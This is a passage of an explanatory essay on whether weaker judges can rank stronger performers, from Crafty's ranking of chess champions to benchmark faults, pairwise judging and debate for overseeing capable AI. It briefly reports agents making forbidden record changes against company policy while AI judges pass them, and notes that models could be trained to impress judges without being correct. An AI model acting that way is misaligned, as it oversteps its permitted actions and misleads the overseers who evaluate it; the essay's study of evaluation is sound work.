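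Two of the studies collected the scores needed to check whether people were worse at rating those who scored higher than they did. The speed daters all took the same vocabulary test, and Heine's observers took the same tests as the strangers in the videos. Heine's 198 observers and 50 strangers form 9,900 pairs in which the researchers could look up who scored higher.

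## Whether a weaker judge can rank stronger performers

Psychologists have rarely measured separately how well people rank others more able than themselves. Chess allows a more direct test, because a program can score every move a champion played and the program's own strength is known from its rating. The best-known attempt used a program weaker than many of the champions it ranked, which started a long argument about whether such a ranking is valid.

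### How Crafty ranked the world champions

In *Computers choose* (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko tried to find the strongest chess player in history. They judged the champions by their moves rather than their results, because champions of different eras never played each other.

The judge was a chess program called Crafty, rated about 2620 Elo. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) gives ratings of around 2800 for world champions since 1972. Crafty should score only about a quarter of the points against a player of that strength.

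Guid and Bratko's *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* gives the full method. Crafty searched 12 plies ahead in each position (a ply is one move by one side) and valued the possible moves in pawns. If its highest-valued move scored 0.50 and the champion's move scored 0.35, the champion's loss was 0.15. Guid and Bratko averaged these losses over more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games in world championship matches. They skipped the first 11 moves of each game, because later champions knew much more about openings, and left out positions that Crafty already rated as won or lost.

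| Place out of 14 | Champion | Average loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capablanca | 0.101 |
| 2 | Kramnik | 0.106 |
| 3 | Karpov | 0.128 |
| 4 | Kasparov | 0.129 |
| 8 | Fischer | 0.138 |
| 14 | Steinitz | 0.230 |

Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, owed his first place in Guid and Bratko's ranking partly to his style. They measured how complex each position was by how much Crafty's choice of best move changed as the engine searched deeper, and Capablanca's positions were the simplest of any champion's. When they estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first and Capablanca second.

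One reader calculated that these figures implied Crafty would gain a pawn on Kasparov every eight moves, which is absurd. Guid and Bratko answered that a score shows only how far a player's choices differ from the program's. So even if the ranking is right, the scores do not measure how much better one champion was than another, or how far any of them was above Crafty.

To check that Crafty was a reasonable judge, Guid and Bratko compared its scores with the results of the games. The player with the lower average loss usually won, and the correlation was 0.89. This is weaker support than it seems, because any program that can recognise a won position would show a strong correlation, even if it penalised the wrong moves. If a game starts level and White wins, the program's evaluation has to move in White's favour at some point, and it does so mainly when the program penalises Black's moves.

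### Good moves that look like mistakes

Søren Riis, a computer scientist who had once been a strong tournament player, thought the whole method was unsound. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), he argued that the method showed only which champion played most like the chess program Crafty. If the same method ranked chess programs, Crafty would come first because it always agrees with its own choices. Programs much stronger than Crafty would tend to be ranked in reverse order, because the stronger a program is, the less it plays like Crafty.

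Riis's best example of the chess program Crafty misjudging a move is Kasparov's bishop move Bh6 against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001. The move was crushing and may have been the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 plies, marked it down by more than two pawns and did not include it among its 20 best moves. Riis also found that Crafty took 0.41 pawns off Fischer for a rook move against Bent Larsen that led to a clear win, and gave a higher score to a move that did not. He found no example of Crafty completely misjudging one of Capablanca's moves.

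Neither game came from a world championship match, so these two moves did not affect the ranking, but a few moves like them could have. If Kasparov had 1,000 positions in the sample, one undeserved penalty of two pawns would raise his average loss by 0.002, which is more than the gap between him and Karpov.

People make the same kind of error. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played at that stage. Expert commentators first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's own model of human play estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would make it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals now regard the move as one of the finest of the match.

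However, some of AlphaGo's strange moves were mistakes, including the ones it played in the fourth game, which Lee won.

Riis also raised an objection that would apply even to a much stronger judge. In theory, every chess position is won, drawn or lost. In a drawn position, all the moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, some of them are much better than others, depending on what that opponent finds difficult. A champion who chooses a risky move because his opponent hates defending may be making the best choice for his purpose, but any program that assumes best play will score the move lower.

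This is a good reason to doubt that average loss measures everything that makes a champion, but it doesn't show that Crafty misranked the champions by the quality of their moves. Guid and Bratko had argued that a judge need only be accurate on average, because occasional errors cancel out over thousands of positions, but whether they do depends on which positions the errors occur in.

### When the judge's mistakes are independent

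Guid and Bratko set out the argument mathematically in a letter that ChessBase printed with Riis's review. For simplicity, they assumed that each position has one best move and *n* inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p*, and the judge finds it with probability *c*. Whoever misses it is equally likely to choose any of the inferior moves. The judge gives the player credit whenever their moves match.

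This can happen in two ways. Both may choose the best move. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is *p* × *c*. Otherwise, both may choose the same inferior move. The probability that both miss the best move is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), and the probability that they then choose the same one of the *n* alternatives is 1/*n*. The player's score from the judge, *p′*, is therefore

p′ = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n

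In Guid and Bratko's example, the judge is right 70 per cent of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, so the formula becomes *p′* = 0.03 + 0.67*p*.

| Player's true accuracy | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

All three scores are far too low, but they are in the right order. The judge also doesn't favour the third player, who is exactly as accurate as the judge, because equal skill helps a player only if he makes the same mistakes as the judge.

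To see when the order survives in general, we can collect the terms that contain *p*:

p′ = (1 − c)/n + p × [c − (1 − c)/n]

A better player gets a higher score if the expression in square brackets is positive, which requires *c* > (1 − *c*)/*n*, or equivalently *c* > 1/(*n* + 1). A judge who picked among the *n* + 1 moves at random would be right 1/(*n* + 1) of the time, so the judge only has to do better than chance. With ten inferior moves, that means being right more than about 9 per cent of the time, however strong the players are.

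Guid (2010) points out in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* that a poor judge needs much more evidence. To separate players who are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time by two standard errors, a perfect judge would need about 100 positions from each player. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time would need about 430, and one who is right 20 per cent of the time would need about 8,300. The last judge would need so many because it would give the players scores of 18.8 and 17.6 per cent, which are only 1.2 points apart.

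An observer who knew *c* and *n* could solve the formula for the players' true accuracy. For example, a score of 63.3 per cent gives (63.3 − 3) / 0.67 = 90 per cent. But measuring the judge's accuracy requires comparing its choices with the ground truth, and an observer with plenty of ground truth would hardly need the judge.

The formula answers the complaint that Crafty was too weak, but not Riis's claim that Crafty gave higher scores to players who resembled it. The formula predicts that a copy of the judge would score 49.9 per cent, but the copy would score 100 because it makes all the same mistakes. The formula was derived by assuming that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the player's.

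### Checks with weaker and stronger programs

Guid and Bratko had no perfect player to check Crafty's ranking of the players, but they could test whether the ranking changed with a different judge. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) later studied how far Crafty could be trusted and concluded that players with clearly different scores would probably keep their order under a stronger program or a deeper search.

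Guid tested weaker versions of Crafty by repeating the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. An early experiment with another program had found that each extra ply added more than 200 rating points, although the gain shrinks at greater depths, so Crafty is a much weaker player at two plies than at 12. The champions whose scores differed clearly from the others' still mostly kept their places. When Guid drew 100 random samples of 500 positions for each champion and ranked the champions at every depth, Capablanca came first 95 per cent of the time.

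The champions in the middle were much harder to separate. The 14 champions form 91 pairs, and Guid found a statistically significant difference in only 48 of them. Fischer's sample had about 600 positions, compared with more than 5,000 for Karpov. In the original study, Crafty searched one ply deeper in endgames. When Guid removed that extra ply, Fischer fell from eighth place to eleventh.

The other test used stronger judges. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko report results from Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, three programs stronger than Crafty. All three ranked Capablanca first, then a control group of other champions, then Euwe and finally Steinitz, at every search depth. This is quite good evidence that Capablanca's high score did not come from a peculiarity of Crafty.

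Guid and Bratko also ranked all 14 champions with Rybka 3, which put Kasparov ahead of Karpov, although Crafty had ranked Karpov higher at every depth. Fischer also did significantly better than he had under Crafty. Guid and Bratko accept that a program's style may affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent. Karpov and Kasparov had similar scores under both programs, so the change in their order is small. Still, Riis would have predicted its direction, since he thought Kasparov's play was too deep for Crafty.

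Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta were not convinced by these checks. In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, they wrote that Crafty's ability to rank its superiors was "counterintuitive and needs to be justified". They pointed out that the ranking varied with the depth of search, so there was no reason to treat the one at 12 plies as final. They also suggested that programmers might have tuned Rybka 3 on Fischer's games. If so, Fischer's improvement might show only that Rybka 3 played like him.

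A better check compares a program's scores with something outside the program. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3 at a depth where they estimated its rating at 2650 to 2700. They took games between players with nearly equal ratings and calculated the average error per move, after adjusting for how far ahead one side was. For games from 2006 to 2009, it fell at every step:

| Players' rating | Average error, in pawns |
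|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.115 |
| 2200 | 0.092 |
| 2400 | 0.074 |
| 2600 | 0.064 |
| 2700 | 0.056 |

The ratings come from game results, which do not depend on Rybka 3's evaluation of the moves, so this is strong evidence that the program ranks groups of players correctly. But only the last group was at or above the program's own level. The figures also average over many players, so if the program underrated a brilliant attacker and overrated others, the errors could cancel out.

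Much stronger programs have since become available. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot analysed 26,000 games with Stockfish, running on a cluster of 640 processors. Alliot estimated how often each champion would go wrong in a given kind of position, and used this to predict matches between them. CNRS News reports that, for champions who had actually played each other, his predictions fitted the official results better than those based on Elo ratings.

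Alliot's ranking put Carlsen first, Kramnik second and Fischer third. It predicted that Kasparov would beat Karpov by 53 to 48 (rounded). Stockfish's results therefore matched Rybka 3's on both points where Rybka 3's had differed from Crafty's. Capablanca, whom Crafty and Rybka 3 had both ranked first, is not among the ten players in Friedel's table. His absence does not prove that the weaker programs were wrong about him, because Alliot compared the champions in their best years and included games outside title matches.

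### When being right costs marks

A weaker judge can also rank stronger performers in reverse order. Hugo, a junior radiologist, judges whether each of ten scans shows a tumour. He is right about the first seven and wrong about the last three. Sara is right about only the first eight, and Yusuf about only the first nine. Nobody knows the true answers yet, so the hospital marks Sara and Yusuf by Hugo's answers. Sara scores nine because she shares two of Hugo's mistakes, while Yusuf scores eight because he shares only one.

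All three agree on the first seven scans. On the eighth, Hugo is wrong and Sara and Yusuf are right, so they each lose a mark. On the ninth, Yusuf is right and loses another mark, while Sara gains one by making the same mistake as Hugo. On the tenth, all three make the same mistake. Sara scores nine out of ten and Yusuf eight, although Yusuf is the better radiologist.

Errors are *nested* when the stronger target is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if there are two possible answers and every target is better than the judge in this way, the judge always reverses their order. The proof is short. A target disagrees with the judge only on questions that the target gets right and the judge gets wrong. These make up *p* − *c* of the total, so the target's score is

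p′ = 1 − (p − c)

Each extra right answer lowers it. The next table compares this with what the same judge, who is right 70 per cent of the time, would report if the errors were independent. Only one of the two possible answers is wrong, so *n* is 1 in the earlier formula.

| Target's true accuracy | Score if errors are independent | Score if errors are nested |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 100% |
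| 80% | 62% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

The judge and the targets are equally accurate in both columns, so an observer cannot use their accuracy to decide whether to believe the ranking. An observer also cannot detect a wrong ranking from the scores alone. If Hugo reports 80 per cent for one colleague and 90 per cent for another, he could have them the wrong way round and the two numbers would look no different.

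More possible answers make the reversal milder but do not remove it. Suppose each question has ten wrong answers, and that when the judge and target are both wrong, they choose the same one a tenth of the time. Under nested errors, targets with accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent would then score 71 and 72 per cent. If the judge and target never chose the same wrong answer, both targets would score 70 per cent and the judge could not rank them.

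The ranking also depends on why the judge gets the hard questions wrong. If Hugo had tossed a coin for the last three scans, he would have agreed with Sara and Yusuf equally often on average. To reverse their order, he has to do worse than chance on the scans where Yusuf outperforms Sara, as he would if something on them misled him. Crafty's verdict on Bh6 was an error of this kind, because the program rated worse moves clearly higher instead of rating them all about the same.

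Perfectly nested errors are probably rare, but partly nested ones are common. Some questions are harder than others for nearly everyone, so the weaker of two people tends to miss the ones the stronger also finds hard. Dorner and colleagues cite work by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, who found that the more accurate of two *classifiers* (programs that sort inputs into categories) was usually right wherever the other was right.

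Dorner and colleagues also found a distorted ranking among language models. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, as the answer key for the ten models that led MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in July 2024. Llama 3 was right on 79 per cent of the questions. Using its answers as the key changed the order of the ten models a great deal, though it did not fully reverse it.

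Dorner and colleagues show that a model's rate of agreement with experts is a weak defence of using it as a judge, though people often offer it as one. If a judge's marks are right 85 per cent of the time, it could still score a target 15 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two targets is safe only if they truly differ by more than 30 points. To safely rank two targets that differ by 2 points, the judge would have to mark correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

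### How many correct answers a judge can save

An observer who distrusts a judge can correct the judge's marks with some ground truth. Suppose the hospital has Hugo mark Yusuf on 100,000 scans and on 500 others, and pays for biopsies on the 500. Hugo gives Yusuf 80 per cent on the large set. On the 500 scans, the biopsies show that Hugo's marks understate Yusuf's accuracy by an average of 10 points. The hospital adds the 10 points and estimates that Yusuf is right 90 per cent of the time.

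This removes the bias whether Hugo's errors are independent or nested. The estimate is still uncertain because the correction is based on only 500 scans, and extending the large set to a million would not change that. Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels, meaning questions with a known correct answer, such a method can save compared with using labels alone.

The number of labels a weaker judge can save depends on how closely its marks follow the true marks from question to question. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the correlation between them is ρ (rho), an observer still needs at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels. With a correlation of 0.5, an observer who would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 750. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses only the judge's marks and the labels, and draws the labelled questions at random.

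The main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the target's answers are. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it marks.

An example shows roughly why. Suppose a target answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 990 of those 1,000 answers correctly. With its ten errors in close to the best possible place, the judge catches all ten of the target's mistakes and wrongly objects to ten good answers. Even then, only half of its objections are sound. The correlation gives a ρ² of about 0.495, just under the limit.

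Most judges save much less. If the target is 90 per cent accurate, the judge is 70 per cent accurate and each question has two possible answers, ρ² is about 0.06 when their errors are independent and 0.03 when they are nested. The judge would save about 64 of 1,000 labels in the first case and 28 in the second.

If a judge's errors are independent, it can rank two targets correctly without any labels, yet it may save very few of the labels needed to measure them. These results are consistent because the first assumes independence, while the theorem covers an observer who does not know how the judge's errors are distributed and has to use labels to find out.

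Dorner and colleagues also calculated the most that real models, used as judges, could reduce the number of labels needed. On MMLU, the judges included GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbots' replies, the judge was GPT-4. The judges could not have halved the number of labels, except when they marked Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. GPT-4 could not have done so even for Llama 3 70B, which was somewhat weaker than itself. Judges did better when they gave a probability for each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly more than halved the labels needed for a model about 5 per cent less accurate than itself, but not for a stronger one.

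All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones are far more capable. The theorem does not depend on which models are used, and it applies equally to human judges. The savings in practice depend on how the judge and target err, and newer models' errors might be more alike or less alike. The theorem does not apply where judging is much easier than answering, as with factoring large numbers, because the judge's marks can then be right more often than the target's answers.

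### Finding out which pattern holds

An observer can test for nested errors on any set of questions whose answers have since become known. Suppose Hugo and Yusuf both read 1,000 old scans for which there are biopsy results, and Hugo reads 700 correctly and Yusuf 900. The observer can then check how Yusuf did on the 300 scans that Hugo got wrong. If their errors are independent, Yusuf should be right on about 270 of these, or 90 per cent, which is his overall rate. If their errors are perfectly nested, all 100 of Yusuf's errors will be among these 300 scans, so he will be right on only 200. A real result will probably fall in between.

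The hospital can test more directly whether Hugo can rank Sara and Yusuf. Each scan has two possible answers, so when Sara and Yusuf agree, Hugo gives them the same mark, and only the scans where they disagree can separate them. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 scans, the hospital needs only those 100 biopsies to learn which of them is better. It can then check how often Hugo sided with whoever was right. If he mostly did, his marks may be some use for ranking the next pair of radiologists, but if he mostly sided with whoever was wrong, using his marks would be worse than having none.

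The test questions have to resemble the ones the observer cares about. Computers have solved every chess endgame with few pieces, so moves in those positions can be checked with certainty. But a program that ranks players well in those endgames might still misjudge a long attack like Kasparov's against Short. For middlegames, researchers could now check Crafty's judgments against a much stronger program to see where Crafty's errors fell. The stronger program would also make mistakes, but it should be right about most of the moves that Crafty got wrong.

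When an observer has no way to check the answers of people more capable than himself, he can study judges weaker than himself. Hugo could ask medical students to rank several junior doctors on scans that he is able to mark. If the students usually get the order right, even though all the doctors are better than they are, he has some reason to trust his own ranking of people above him. The inference is risky because experts may see things that mislead the junior doctors judging them, while students judging junior doctors may face no similar problem.

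Guid's test of Crafty at different depths has a similar weakness. All the versions used the same rules to evaluate positions, so they could share errors that comparing them would not reveal. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov whether it searched 2 plies ahead or 12, and only a program with different chess knowledge gave a reason to doubt that ranking.

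## Judging AI systems that exceed human experts

Guid and Bratko could eventually compare Crafty's ranking of the champions with rankings from stronger chess programs. Researchers who evaluate the best AI systems often have no stronger judge. They usually start with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key. A benchmark works as long as its key is correct and some of its tasks are hard enough. Both conditions become less likely to hold as the systems improve. Once the best systems all score close to the maximum, their scores no longer distinguish them, a problem researchers call *saturation*.

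### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems based on real faults in open-source software. An AI system receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, then writes a repair. It passes if the repaired code satisfies hidden tests, some of which came with the developers' original repair. Three experts screened each problem before the benchmark was released in 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

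OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code. Its hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another case, the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three although the description includes only one.

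Of the benchmark's 500 problems, 82 are faulty. A system that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6 per cent, so a score of 80.9 per cent may already have been close to the benchmark's real ceiling.

A system can pass a faulty test if it was trained on the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems, so those problems must have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not in the problem description but appears in the model's written reasoning as an addition in a later version of the software.

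A wrong answer key can put a worse solver ahead of a better one. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten. Lena answers all 100 correctly and scores 90. Kofi correctly answers 86 of the 90 questions the key has right, and on five of the other ten he gives the same wrong answer as the key, so he scores 91. Better solvers also lose more marks to the key's errors. Someone who answers only five of those ten questions correctly loses five marks, whereas Lena loses ten.

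OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If the estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes, so faulty tasks can also overstate a system's ability.

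Engineers and AI agents both took part in this second audit, and OpenAI notes that better models make such faults easier to find. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in the review that relied mainly on agents.

A benchmark with a sound answer key and hard enough tasks can detect and rank systems that are more capable than the people running it. With these keys, a lead of two or three points near the top is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

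### What exhausted questions still reveal

Two systems may reach the correct answer to a question in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether a judge can use these differences to tell how capable the systems are.

The researchers recreated the problem using models whose abilities they could measure. They took the models released in one half-year as targets and those from the previous half-year as references. They counted a question as saturated if the three best reference models had all answered it correctly. The judge saw only correct answers to saturated questions, with the working. The researchers held back the harder questions and used them, with item response theory, to measure each target's capability.

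Their best method was *pairwise judging*. The judge, one of the three best reference models, read two models' answers to the same question and picked the more capable model. The researchers first had it compare reference models with each other, to learn how its choices varied with known differences in ability. Suppose it picks the better model by 3 to 1 when the two are one unit apart. If it then picks a new model over one of the references by 9 to 1, the new model should be about two units above that reference, because 9 is 3 × 3. Elo ratings turn odds into distances in much the same way.

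Across 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a typical error of about 0.5 units (mean squared error 0.26). Assuming that each new model was as capable as the average reference model gave a typical error of about 1.2 units (mean squared error 1.37). Pairwise judging is therefore accurate enough to place a new model roughly, but not to rank the leaders. In mathematics, the three best models of early 2026 were within 0.13 units of each other.

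The method did not become less accurate as the targets moved further above the best reference model, which is encouraging for anyone who has to judge a system more capable than themselves. Hiding the models' reasoning, which companies often keep private, more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even so, pairwise judging beat the simple assumption every time for six private models tested on coding with their reasoning hidden.

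Pairwise judging failed badly in early 2025, when companies began releasing many *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. Judges from the previous half-year underestimated these models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the long working from what the judges read only about halved the squared error. Over the whole period studied, pairwise judging did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten tests in mathematics and science. Adding more questions sometimes made the predictions worse, probably because the judge repeated the same bias on each one.

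The researchers conclude that the choice of judge among the three best reference models matters little. Changing the judge typically moved the squared error by 0.30, much less than the typical gap of 1.09 between pairwise judging and the simple assumption. But 0.30 is more than the method's average error. All three models were also among the strongest in their reference group, so the result does not show that a much weaker judge would do as well.

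A judge can also prefer the right model for a poor reason. In one example, two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the more capable one because it had derived the result instead of recalling it. The judge missed a mistake in the derivation, which gives a sum as 1 when it should be 2. When the judge rated the answers separately, it gave each 6 out of 10. A company could presumably train a model to win such comparisons by adding impressive derivations, without making it more capable. The answers in this study came from ordinary benchmark runs, in which models were not rewarded for impressing a judge.

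Pairwise judging can roughly estimate the size of a capability gap, and the researchers tested it where they knew the ground truth. An evaluator who had run out of hard questions could not notice a failure like the one in early 2025.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak judge may do better with help from a *debate*, in which two more capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument can still recognise it when someone points it out. If one system wrongly claims that a program can sort any list, the other can name a list on which the program fails, and the judge only has to check that list.

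*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate in which neither side has to defend a view it rejects. A *proposer* solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a *critic* says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the same judge also heard the proposer argue alone, which researchers call *consultancy*. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles. Automatic tests for the programs and hidden solutions for the puzzles showed whether the judge's verdicts were right, as far as the programming tests were sound.

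| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

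The judge's score combines how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so the judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. With a simpler set of instructions, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

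The gap in solving ability does not explain which pairs gained. The debater's lead over the judge is 8.5 points in the first pair and 8.7 in the gpt-oss pair, yet only the first gained much. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges did much less of their own checking when they had a critic. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more.

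The judges in this experiment marked individual solutions and did not detect, rank or measure the ability of whoever produced them. More accurate marks could make a ranking of ability more reliable, particularly if the judge would otherwise approve a weaker target's wrong answers.

### Seven judges of one tournament

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, used debates to rank the models taking part. They took 50 multiple-choice questions and removed the wrong options. In each debate, one model defended the official answer and the other had to invent and defend a different one. The judge did not know which answer was official. Four models debated every question against each other in both roles, and each of seven judges judged a separate tournament.

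| Judge, from strongest to weakest | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 63.7% | 42.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.7% | 64.0% | 38.0% | 20.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67.3% | 63.3% | 42.3% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the questions | 56.3% | 55.7% | 49.0% | 39.0% |
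| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 49.7% |

The percentages are the share of its 300 debates that each debater won. The first six judges all ranked the debaters in the same order, which matches the order of the debaters' accuracy when answering the questions alone (70, 62, 38 and 34 per cent). Mixtral 8×7B correctly ranked two models that were both well above it.

With the seventh judge, Mistral 7B, each debater won about half of its debates. The judge kept failing to give its verdicts in the required form, and when it did, the program awarded the win to whoever was defending the official answer, a role each debater had in half of its debates. This shows that the judge could not follow the instructions, but it is not evidence that a judge at that level could not tell a better argument from a worse one.

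The weaker judges kept the debaters in the same order, but with smaller gaps between them. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the best debater finished 57 percentage points ahead of the worst, and with Llama 3.1 8B only 13 points ahead. With Llama, the top two were also only five wins apart, which could easily be chance. The tournament therefore ranked the debaters fairly well, but the number of wins depended as much on the judge as on how far apart the debaters were.

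Debate also helped reveal memorisation, which had inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified. When Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, its accuracy rose from 50 to 82 per cent, but it won only 46 per cent of its debates against the original version.

Cao and Zhao argue that weak judges could use debates to assess even superintelligent systems. That is a long extrapolation from a model that answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly. In half of its debates, a model can win only by persuading the judge to accept an answer other than the official one. Cao and Zhao expect empty rhetoric to fail on harder questions, but a more capable debater might be better at making a wrong answer convincing.

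### When a stronger judge does not help

Many AI systems now work as *agents*, which take actions as well as answering questions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and an AI judge that reads the transcript passes the agent.

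Two people marked 120 such conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the company's records, and 55 that were entirely correct. Im then compared the verdicts of several AI judges with these marks.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
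| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the company's policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule uses no AI. It checks whether the task called for a change to the records and whether one happened. Someone must specify in advance when a change is appropriate, so the rule already contains part of the correct answer.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so GPT-5.6 Sol was judging systems less capable than itself. It still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. It was better than the smaller judges at deciding whether the agent had handled the request correctly, agreeing with the human marks about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the policy, its agreement fell to 58 per cent because it marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

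A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In Im's full set of 2,160 conversations, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice 98.2 per cent of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time. The human marks are imperfect too. The two people who gave them worked for the same organisation and at first agreed on whether an agent had followed the policy in only 65 per cent of cases.

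These judges were marking single conversations, which is harder than ranking agents over many tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents that build financial spreadsheets. Its usual judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, was 96.4 per cent accurate against human experts' marks. A stronger model, Fable 5.1, then re-marked 303 attempts by three agents. It was stricter but ranked the agents in the same order. One of the agents was based on Fable 5.1, so at least one of the agents the weaker judge had ranked was more capable than it was. However, three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so two judges ranking them at random would agree one time in six.

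A judge's accuracy may depend more on what it has to notice than on how capable it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on web agents' work that experts had already labelled. The strongest judges were slightly better than a small one at telling success from failure. All the judges could tell when an agent was repeating itself needlessly, but they were poor at noticing unintended side effects.

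An evaluator can estimate how often a system fails by having an AI judge mark its replies, then correcting the result with a small sample that people have also marked. Suppose the judge flags 30 per cent of all replies as failures, and in the sample it catches 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good replies. The judge would flag 10 per cent of replies if the system never failed and 80 per cent if it always did. Thirty per cent is two sevenths of the way from 10 to 80, so the system probably fails about 29 per cent of the time.

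With a small sample, the judge's two error rates are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts them to a range that the human marks support, and estimates them together with the failure rate. This reduced the squared error by up to 9 per cent compared with similar methods. A version that allows the judge to be more reliable on some replies than others reduced it by up to 30 per cent. But the method assumes that the human marks are right, which is least safe to assume when the system is more capable than the people marking it.

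### Winning approval without being right

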